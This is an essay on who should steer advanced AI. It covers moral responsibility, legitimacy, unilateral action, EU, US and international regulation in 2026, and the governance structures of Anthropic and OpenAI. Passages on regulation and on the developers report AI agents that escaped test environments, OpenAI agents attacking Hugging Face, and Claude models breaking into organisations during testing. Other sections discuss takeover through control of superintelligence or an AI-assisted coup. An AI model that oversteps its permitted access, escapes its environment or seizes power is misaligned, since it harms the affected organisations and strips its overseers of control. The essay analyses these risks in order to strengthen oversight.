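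In a later book, Young gave four considerations for deciding how much each person should do. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay, lists them as people's power, how much they are privileged by the injustice, their interest in ending it, and how well they can act together. With AI, executives have power and investors are privileged. Young people whose first jobs may disappear have a strong interest in ending the injustice but little power. A trade union can do things that its members can't do separately.

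The review essay argues that Young gives up on liability too soon. If two people each light a fire big enough to destroy a house, both are liable, even though the house would have burned down with only one of the fires. Blame can also mobilise people. When campaigners blamed Nike for sweatshops, many shoppers felt that they should act too. This criticism is more convincing for frontier AI, which a few identifiable companies build, than for clothing. Young's approach is better suited to gradual disempowerment, in which millions of ordinary decisions to automate could add up to a loss that nobody chose.

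### The problem of many hands

Even within one government, so many officials contribute to decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for the result. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Suppose a ministry's AI system wrongly stops thousands of people's benefits. The developers built what the ministry ordered, the testers checked what they had time to check, and the minister signed a summary. Actors far outside the ministry may also shape AI. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, lists chip suppliers, universities, standard-setting bodies and the media among them.

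People usually blame whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and did so willingly. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that he and others have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short when people act together.

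A more careful test of causation, which some courts use, removes part of the difficulty. Suppose all five members of a board vote to release a dangerous model, and three votes are enough. No single vote made a difference, because the motion would have passed without it. But under this test, a vote is a cause if it was a necessary part of some group of votes that was enough to pass the motion. Each vote was a necessary part of a group of three, so every member helped to cause the release.

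That helps to assign blame afterwards, but five people can share the blame for something none of them had the job of preventing. An organisation can create that job in advance, for instance by requiring a named director to approve or refuse each release.

Organisations can have duties as well. Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, describes a growing consensus among philosophers that states are moral agents because they have clear membership rules and decision-making procedures, and can act on their decisions. Companies meet the same conditions, but the AI industry as a whole doesn't, so it can't decide to slow down. Its members may still have a duty to create a way to act as a group, such as an agreement with inspectors or a law that binds every company.

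### Duties to future people

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that greater technological power gives us duties to more people. Earlier ethics could focus on neighbours and contemporaries, because people could seldom foresee or control how their actions affected anyone else. Once people can alter the conditions of life centuries from now, they owe something to those who will live then. Jonas's model was a parent's responsibility for a baby, which comes from the parent's power and the baby's dependence and doesn't require the baby to give anything in return.

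If lock-in is possible, this duty could extend to everyone who will ever live. But future people can't authorise anyone to act for them or contradict a ruler who claims to know what they need. Jonas himself thought an autocracy might be better than a democracy at imposing the sacrifices needed to keep future people safe. Moving from a duty to protect them to a right to rule on their behalf is dangerous, because permanent rule by a self-appointed guardian would leave later generations unable to choose for themselves.

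### What gives a right to decide

Seth Lazar, in *Lecture I* (2024), asks three questions about anyone who holds power: what they use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. Good results answer only the first. Imagine a ruler who has always decided wisely but whom nobody can question or remove. The ruler's subjects still risk mistreatment if the ruler changes, they don't stand as equals, and they have no part in running their own society. (Lazar calls the right to govern "authority" and uses "legitimacy" for fair procedure, though he notes that most political philosophers use "legitimacy" for the right itself.)

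A fair procedure gives people some power over those who govern them. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar draws on the rule of law for his standards, which include that decision-makers should treat like cases alike. People should also be able to learn why a decision went against them and contest it, and someone should be able to review the decision-makers' conduct and dismiss them if they persistently abuse their position. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) adds a practical reason for such limits: people who hold power illegitimately are unlikely to use it wisely in the long run.

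Lazar thinks fair procedures aren't enough, because the right to govern has to come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures. He finds that Facebook's Oversight Board often makes reasonable decisions and often follows impeccable procedures, but it exists only because the company decided to create it.

Lazar's clearest example is Covid-19 contact tracing. Contact-tracing apps needed Apple's and Google's cooperation to work well on phones, and the companies adopted a system that protected privacy but couldn't support human contact tracers. Lazar objects that two companies made the choice for everyone, instead of democratic health authorities, though he doesn't say they chose wrongly. Britain tried to build an app with a central database and abandoned it in June 2020. Some people were glad that somebody could refuse governments a record of whom everyone had met, but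 a court or a legislature could also have refused, and citizens would have had more say over either.

Others think authority can rest on expertise. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people have reason to obey an authority if doing so reliably works better than relying on their own judgement. An AI company might claim authority on this basis because its researchers understand the technology better than legislators do. The claim is plausible for technical questions, such as whether a safety test is reliable, but weak for deciding how much risk a society should accept in return for faster cures, because knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide that for other people.

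Consent matters even more when AI can make disobedience impossible. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world whose software prevents forbidden acts. It needs no police, but its residents could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules. People can refuse to comply with an ordinary law and perhaps force their rulers to reconsider. When software makes refusal impossible, they need a say before the rule takes effect.

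### A company with a duty but no mandate

Suppose an AI company discovers that its unreleased model can break into the computers of most hospitals and power stations. Rivals will probably have similar models within six months, and only this company can find the flaws in those computers before then. It also helped to create the danger and profits from the technology, so it has a strong duty to act. But its directors answer to shareholders, and the people who depend on those hospitals and power stations had no say in choosing them.

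| What the company might do | Whom this would bind | May it decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back its own model | Mainly itself | Yes |
| Warn governments and software makers | Nobody | Yes |
| Choose which countries get repairs first | People who have to wait | Only until a public body can take over |
| Enter other people's computers to repair them | Owners who haven't agreed | No |
| Disable its rivals' data centres | Rivals and their customers | No |

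Lazar accepts that people need no further authorisation for decisions that are properly theirs alone. Holding back a product is close to being such a decision. The need for authorisation grows the more a decision affects other people's lives.

Repairing other people's computers without permission might do a great deal of good. In April 2021, the FBI removed hackers' back doors from hundreds of American computers without first asking the owners, but a court had authorised it. The company could give officials its evidence and offer to do the technical work under their direction. Lack of authority would be a poor excuse for doing nothing, since the company needs no authority to hold back its model or issue a warning.

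### If the rightful body fails to act

Suppose the government ignores the warning. If the legislature has heard the evidence and voted against action, it has made a decision, perhaps a bad one. The company may publish what it knows, campaign for a different law and restrain itself, but disagreeing with the vote doesn't give it the right to govern. If the government has cancelled elections, it has damaged its claim to decide. Its citizens are then entitled to replace it, but its powers don't pass to whoever has the best AI.

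The case for acting without authority is stronger when the legislature can't meet in time. Lazar allows that a grave and urgent threat might justify unaccountable power if there is no other way to address it. He thinks such emergencies should be rare. If people can reasonably make the power accountable, they should do that instead of arguing that the threat outweighs the objection to it.

Abraham Lincoln faced this problem in April 1861. With Congress out of session and the Civil War beginning, he let the army detain people without bringing them before a judge. The chief justice ruled that only Congress could permit this, but Lincoln continued the detentions. He defended himself to Congress when it met in July, and it authorised such detentions in 1863. His conduct is still controversial, but it is easier to defend because Congress could have refused its approval and voters could have removed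 him in 1864.

A company that took control of superintelligence to keep it from worse people might become too powerful for anyone to refuse it approval afterwards. If the company had raced to build the technology, it would also have helped create the emergency. That would strengthen its duty to help, but wouldn't give it the right to direct the response. An emergency predicted for years is also a weak excuse for acting without consent, because there was time to seek authority beforehand.

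Letting each organisation decide for itself also makes a disastrous mistake more likely. Suppose ten organisations could each take some drastic step, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it must. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. An organisation that is sure it must act should therefore ask why others with the same evidence have held back.

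If an unauthorised act really were the only way to prevent human extinction, someone able to do it should, because survival matters more than procedure. They should go no further than the danger requires, report what they did at once, and accept the judgement of those who had the right to decide. A permanent seizure of power would fail these conditions, however good the motive, because it would leave nobody able to judge those who seized it.

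### Four tests for anyone who wants to steer

These arguments suggest four tests for governments, companies, wealthy patrons, researchers and the public:

1. Ability: do they have the knowledge and means to change the outcome?
2. Authorisation: did the people bound by their decisions choose them, directly or through representatives?
3. Accountability: can those people find out what they did, contest it and remove them?
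4. Speed: can they act before the outcome becomes too hard to change?

Ability and speed mainly affect who has a duty to act, while authorisation and accountability affect who may decide for others. A company's speed and skill don't give it a mandate to decide for others. A legislature that can't act in time may keep its right to decide but lose the chance to use it.

Someone can also be authorised without being accountable, or the reverse. Voters may elect a leader who later uses an automated army to stay in office. A company may face lawsuits and fines even though nobody outside it chose its directors.

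No existing body has a mandate from everyone superintelligence would affect. An elected government has a better claim than a company's board to decide for its own citizens, but neither has a mandate from people in other countries.

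## Should governments steer?

Elected governments have a stronger mandate than companies or wealthy patrons and are more accountable, because citizens can vote them out and courts can overturn their decisions. But they act more slowly and often know less about AI than the companies they oversee. They could also do great harm with AI, since they already command police and armies.

### What only a government can do

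A company that slows down can't make its rivals slow down too, but a government can punish any company in its territory that refuses. A fine may be too small to deter a company, however. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could earn an extra €2 billion by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. The maximum fine would be €600 million, leaving the company €1.4 billion ahead even if it were certain to pay. The EU can also restrict the model's access to its market, and losing some 450 million potential users could cost the company more than the fine.

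Companies could choose to share the profits of AI, but they could also stop when profits fell or a new chief executive took over. A government can tax these companies every year and spend the money on people who have lost their wages.

Governments can also sign treaties and control what crosses their borders. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department used this power, which no American company has over its competitors, to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

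Above all, citizens can authorise a government to act. In the November 2026 US midterms, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing. He adds that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

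But Americans also elected President Trump, who opposes binding rules. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic Party would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. A mandate gives a government the right to decide, but doesn't guarantee it will do what most citizens want. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures with support in both parties, such as making companies protect their models from theft.

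### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, on 21 April 2021. That draft contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, largely after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than four years after the proposal, and the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

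When the Commission made its proposal, the best-known language model was GPT-3. METR later estimated that it could complete tasks that take a skilled person about nine seconds. By May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take 16 hours or more, over 6,000 times as long. The ratio is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two estimates, but under any plausible correction, AI capabilities still advanced much faster than European lawmaking.

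The slow process had one advantage. If legislators had finished the Act in 2021, it would have barely covered the models that now matter most, and legislators would have had to amend it.

Governments can move faster when a harm is obvious and the remedy is narrow. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women without their consent. European legislators added a ban on AI systems that produce such images to a bill they were already considering. The ban started to apply on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

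The same bill delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit. Those rules were due in August 2026. Most now start in December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices start in August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. That is a reasonable excuse for a company trying to comply, but the delay means people turned down for jobs by an algorithm will wait sixteen more months for protection.

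Some reforms would be faster to make than the AI Act, which needed the agreement of 27 governments and a parliament. A single department issued the American chip restrictions. But a later official could repeal such rules just as quickly, so they are a poor way to change a society's basic institutions.

### Thirty-six people to evaluate the models

Days before the Commission gained its new powers, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The companies it supervises employ thousands. Thirty-six people could not hope to find every dangerous ability in every new model by themselves.

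The Act makes their job easier by requiring companies to supply the evidence. In late August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set covered developers' security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Companies that give misleading answers risk a fine, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

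The agents that escaped during tests in 2026 posed a harder problem. The AI Office questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about these incidents, with help from a scientific panel that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. An official replied that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. A court may have to decide whose reading is right.

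This dispute matters beyond a single attack. In an intelligence explosion, a company might use the most capable systems for internal research for months before selling access to anyone outside. If the Commission can act only after a model is on sale or has escaped, it can't supervise the company during those months, when supervision would be most useful. An inspector with a right to enter the company during training would close much of that gap. The evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would have such access, but only with the companies' permission.

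### Promises made at the White House

The American government has mostly asked companies for promises. At the White House on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. That day, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from breaking into other people's computers, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

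The accord seems to have no legal force. Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out that nothing published by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. At its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report on the risks and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. The task force's leaders had nevertheless warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents.

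The promises became more definite after the companies met with the task force on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by that date. Outsiders can at least check whether each company has met these deadlines.

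But each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million in 2000 from the energy company Enron, whose books it audited, and more than half of that was for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a separate board to inspect the auditors of public companies. The accord has no such board, so an auditor who finds a serious problem may have to choose between reporting it and keeping the client.

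Clayton, who used to chair America's stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to finance as a model, where regulators worked out risk models together with the industry. But the agency's own history gives reason for caution. From 2004, it let large investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, provided they volunteered for its supervision. By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had needed rescuing. Christopher Cox, then chairman, ended the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work".

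The financial crisis had many causes, and a mandatory scheme built on the same models might also have failed. But the crisis does show how a regulator can come to judge an industry's risks by relying on the industry's own calculations. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. This can happen without bribery if the companies alone have the data and officials hope to work for them later.

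Voluntary cooperation works better when companies gain from it. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they find software flaws and release fixes. A company has a reason to take part if its own systems become safer, but it has no such reason to give up a lead over its rivals.

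The accord might also have more legal effect than its signatories expect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has used this power against companies that broke privacy promises. It could do the same for AI safety promises. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force, but he would be suing companies over what the president calls self-regulation.

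### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states have gone further than Congress. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a usual reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has also regulated particular uses of AI. In August 2025, it banned offering therapy delivered by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

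California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. The invented company, with a turnover of €20 billion, takes in more than $1 million an hour. These penalties can't deter a company that expects to gain billions by breaking the law. The disclosure may still be valuable, because investors, journalists and other governments can act on a public incident report. An executive who ignores a published safety plan also has to explain why.

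The states' position is also insecure. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but courts could strike some down, and Congress could replace them all with a weaker national standard.

### When the government is also the customer

A government that regulates AI may also want to use as much of it as possible. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same document calls for systems that people can control and for clear accountability.

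According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons to ensure that they operate within the chain of command. That protects against a rogue officer or a machine that acts on its own, but not against an unlawful order from the top, which is how AI could help a president carry out a coup.

Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. There is a good argument for this, because voters didn't choose the directors of AI companies, and a supplier that could veto military decisions would have power without a mandate. But the government could also cancel a company's contracts to punish it for refusing to build a system for monitoring protesters. If soldiers are no longer needed to carry out such orders, the engineers who build the machines may be among the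 last people able to refuse.

Congress can separate these two cases by deciding which uses of AI are illegal. A supplier would then have to accept the government's lawful policies but would be entitled to refuse the rest. Without such a law, the executive decides both which uses are acceptable and which companies to punish for disagreeing.

### What governments owe people in other countries

Governments answer to their own citizens, but AI will affect people in other countries too. After his trip to Asia in November, Trump told reporters that he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That might suit American voters, but people in India or Kenya who would have liked the jobs, or some influence over the technology, can't vote in American elections.

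Governments usually take account of each other's citizens through negotiation. In September 2026, the United States and China held a dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's goals for the new dialogue included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and opening a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

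Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would be or when they would start. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but neither government included this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

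An unwritten agreement leaves open which operations are "major" and what counts as human involvement. An officer who approves a hundred machine-selected targets an hour is involved in every strike but doesn't really judge any of them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House published. Neither commitment includes any means of inspection.

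The talks are still worth having. A warning channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Neither country has to give up an advantage to use it, whereas a limit on the pace of AI development would require both to do so. Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its chip restrictions, and China objected.

The United Nations includes nearly every country but can't compel any of them to regulate AI. In August 2025, its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence on the effects of non-military AI but doesn't recommend policies. The United States voted against the panel's members when the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

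The UN's climate panel shows how much such a body can achieve. Its first report in 1990 helped lead to a climate treaty two years later, but greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for decades. A shared account of the facts can help governments that want an agreement, but it does little to persuade a government that expects to gain an advantage by staying out.

| Measure | Penalty for ignoring it | Position in early December 2026 |
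|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and possible loss of market access | In force, with companies under questioning |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Fines, once the rules apply | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's frontier AI law | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
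| White House accord | None stated | Auditors due by 31 December |
| US-China understandings | None | No published rules |
| UN panel and dialogue | None | Advice and discussion only |

Only the EU's rules carry penalties big enough to matter to a large AI company, but few of the leading companies are based there. The US government has much more power over those companies and has chosen to use very little of it, though its policy could change sooner than the technology does. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that the EU was considering a global deal on AI after the American midterms.

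### How a project could become a world government

All these measures assume that governments will remain stronger than the companies they regulate. In Forethought's series on improving the future, MacAskill argues that whoever controls superintelligence might become something like a world government without planning to.

The people who build a superintelligence have to decide whom it obeys, or which constitution it follows. No constitution covers every case, so somebody must be able to amend it. The obvious candidate is the governing board of the project building the superintelligence. If superintelligent labour soon made up more than 99 per cent of the economy, or gave the project a decisive military advantage, the board could determine what happened to everyone else. The board would also decide whether to return power to elected leaders.

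The British East India Company is a partial precedent. It began as a trading company and came to rule much of India with its own army. Parliament brought it under increasing control from 1773 and ended its rule in 1858. Parliament could do this because the British state was always stronger than the company, and the company needed the state's charter and protection. A board that controlled superintelligence might not need a charter or protection from any state.

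MacAskill's argument applies only if one project pulls far ahead of its rivals. Nobody can be sure whether that will happen, so every project should have rules that would be good enough if it did pull far ahead.

### Private firms, a nation or an alliance?

Regulated private firms are closest to what exists now. Company boards make most decisions, and the government of the country where they are based can overrule them. Competition is another check, because customers and employees who distrust one company can go to another. This arrangement fails if companies become so capable that the regulator can't keep up. It also fails if the government takes over the leading company at the last moment, creating a national project without any of the safeguards that careful planning would have included.

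Nick Bostrom suggested a version of this arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more private companies would develop AGI, and people anywhere in the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies, which would also have stronger corporate governance than usual. Bostrom compares this with a national effort like the Manhattan Project and with international ones modelled on Intelsat or CERN, the European physics laboratory. His proposal relies on established company law and stock markets, so it doesn't require countries to set up a new international body quickly. Foreigners who could buy shares would also have more reason to want the project to succeed than if they were excluded.

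Owning shares in an AI company is a poor substitute for having a vote. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth and the richest tenth own about three quarters. If people invested in proportion to their wealth, the poorest half would hold about 2 per cent of the shareholder votes. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, but the poorest governments could afford the fewest. Every shareholder would also depend on the host government, which could nationalise the company just as it became powerful.

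A national project would give final authority to a head of government or the officials they appointed. Citizens could vote that leader out, and a legislature could refuse to fund the project, but secrecy weakens both checks. Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945, and most members of Congress had voted to fund it without knowing what it was. If a leader gained control of superintelligence before the legislature knew it existed, a vote to cut the budget would come too late.

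A national project might also accelerate the change that officials wanted to control. MacAskill estimates that pooling the companies' chips would quickly roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. He suggests that a country trying to slow an intelligence explosion should leave the chips with the companies. But a country with a long lead could pause at a dangerous point without falling behind, which companies racing each other could not do.

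In a multilateral project, a council of member governments would make the final decisions. This spreads power more widely, but how well it works depends on the voting rule. Suppose three governments control changes to a superintelligence's basic instructions. Each independently has a 10 per cent chance of supporting a seizure of power and a 10 per cent chance of blocking an urgent repair.

| Who must agree | Chance that a seizure of power is approved | Chance that an urgent repair is blocked |
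|---|---|---|
| One government alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Majority voting makes both mistakes less likely. Giving every member a veto almost eliminates the first but makes the second much more common. The figures are too optimistic if the strongest member can pressure the others, because their mistakes would no longer be independent. That member might also leave and continue alone, as the United States could have done with Intelsat, or keep the data centres on its own soil and ignore the council.

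| Structure | Final authority | Main checks | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private firms | Company boards, unless the host government overrules them | Regulators, courts and rival companies | Companies outrun the regulator |
| Open Global Investment | The same, with shareholders from many countries | Regulators, courts and foreign investors | The rich hold most votes, or the host government seizes the company |
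| National project | A head of government or appointed officials | Legislature, courts and voters | One leader takes control, or rivals start a race |
| Multilateral project | A council of member governments | Other members' votes | Deadlock, or the strongest member takes over |

MacAskill leans towards a multilateral project, even one limited to the United States and a few allies, or a national project that spreads power widely within the country. He accepts that a joint project with China looks extremely unlikely, but notes that Egypt and Israel became partners in the late 1970s after several wars. His preference is sound if one project will get far ahead of the others. If progress stays gradual, several regulated companies in several countries would be safer, because merging them would create the single powerful body that people fear.

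Some smaller countries could bargain for a say over advanced AI instead of waiting to be offered one. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the chip industry, and their factories and machines would take years to copy. MacAskill thinks this would give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, when the leading project needed more chips than it had. As a condition of supply, they could ask for seats on the project's board or inspectors in its data centres. They would have to ask while the project still needed them, since a superintelligence might eventually design its own chip factories.

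## Should AI companies steer?

While governments negotiate, the leading AI companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. They are already steering, although nobody outside the companies chose them to. Their defenders think this can work if the most careful companies stay ahead and bind themselves to put safety before profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to bind themselves, and events in 2026 strained those efforts.

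### The case for the developers

Developers know things about their models that outsiders can't easily learn, such as what happened during training and which internal tests went badly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that evaluators understand the company's systems less well than its own staff do. A law can make a company hand over documents, but officials still have to know which ones to ask for.

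Companies can also act quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models within days of a security failure, far sooner than legislators could have passed a law to make it stop.

Anthropic's main justification for building frontier AI is that if a careful company left the race, less careful ones would lead it. Suppose superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if a careless developer built it, and a 5 per cent chance if a careful one did. If the careful company competes and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk falls from 20 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

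But the careful company also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. If the extra competition leaves less time for safety work and raises both risks by 60 per cent, to 8 and 32 per cent, the average is 20 per cent again and the company has not reduced it. The argument therefore depends on evidence that such a company improves its rivals more than it hurries them, and nobody has a good measure of either effect. It also relies on the company's own judgement that it is the careful one, which the leaders of every laboratory can believe about themselves.

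### Why companies are poor judges of pace

Customers can leave an AI company and shareholders can sell their shares, but a patient whose hospital loses its records to a runaway AI agent may be neither a customer nor a shareholder. Investors also don't bear the full cost of a disaster. If a company worth $1 trillion does $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $1 trillion, yet they keep the profits if the gamble succeeds.

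Competition also makes restraint risky, because a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing for Anthropic's share sale that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. If he is right, the company that talks most about AI's dangers has told investors that it depends on one of the developments it considers most dangerous.

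The developers' claim to superior knowledge has also looked weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. Both companies had the best evidence about what their models were doing, but neither had looked at it in time.

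### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors have wide discretion in balancing these interests, so it matters a lot who appoints them.

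Four of Anthropic's seven directors come from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees choose new members by majority vote and can renew each other's one-year terms without limit.

Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, so they can fill those seats without anyone else's support. Each founder who stays with the company has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

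The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust can't appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders could each count on three directors, and the deciding vote would belong to someone both had accepted. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, though he expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

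The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to change the directors and rely on the new board to act. That might work in a dispute that lasts months, but it is a slow way to stop a model release that is days away.

### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The foundation initially owned about 26 per cent of the company's shares. It appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can block the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety standards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated safeguards of this kind before they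 let the restructuring go ahead.

The foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, because it controls the whole board and can stop a release directly. However, the foundation and the company started with almost the same directors, who would have had to overrule themselves. Delaware therefore required that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors not sit on the company's board.

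The foundation also has a financial conflict that Anthropic's trustees don't. Most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so if it held back a profitable model, it might have less money to give away.

A board's formal power over an AI company can be ineffective in practice, as it was at OpenAI. In November 2023, the company's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but standing by their decision could have left OpenAI with almost no employees.

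| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Nothing directly, but it can replace three directors alone and a fourth with consent |
| Anthropic's founders, through their special share | Nobody, since membership belongs to the co-founders | The election of three directors they oppose |
| Anthropic's board | The trust and the shareholders | Any release or training run, and it can dismiss the chief executive |
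| OpenAI Foundation's board | Its existing members | Nothing directly, but it can replace any of the company's directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | The release of a model |
| OpenAI Group's board | The foundation | Any release or training run, and it can dismiss the chief executive |

People outside the companies choose none of these bodies. Self-appointed trustees may be wiser than shareholders, but the public can't remove them either.

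### What a stock market listing changes

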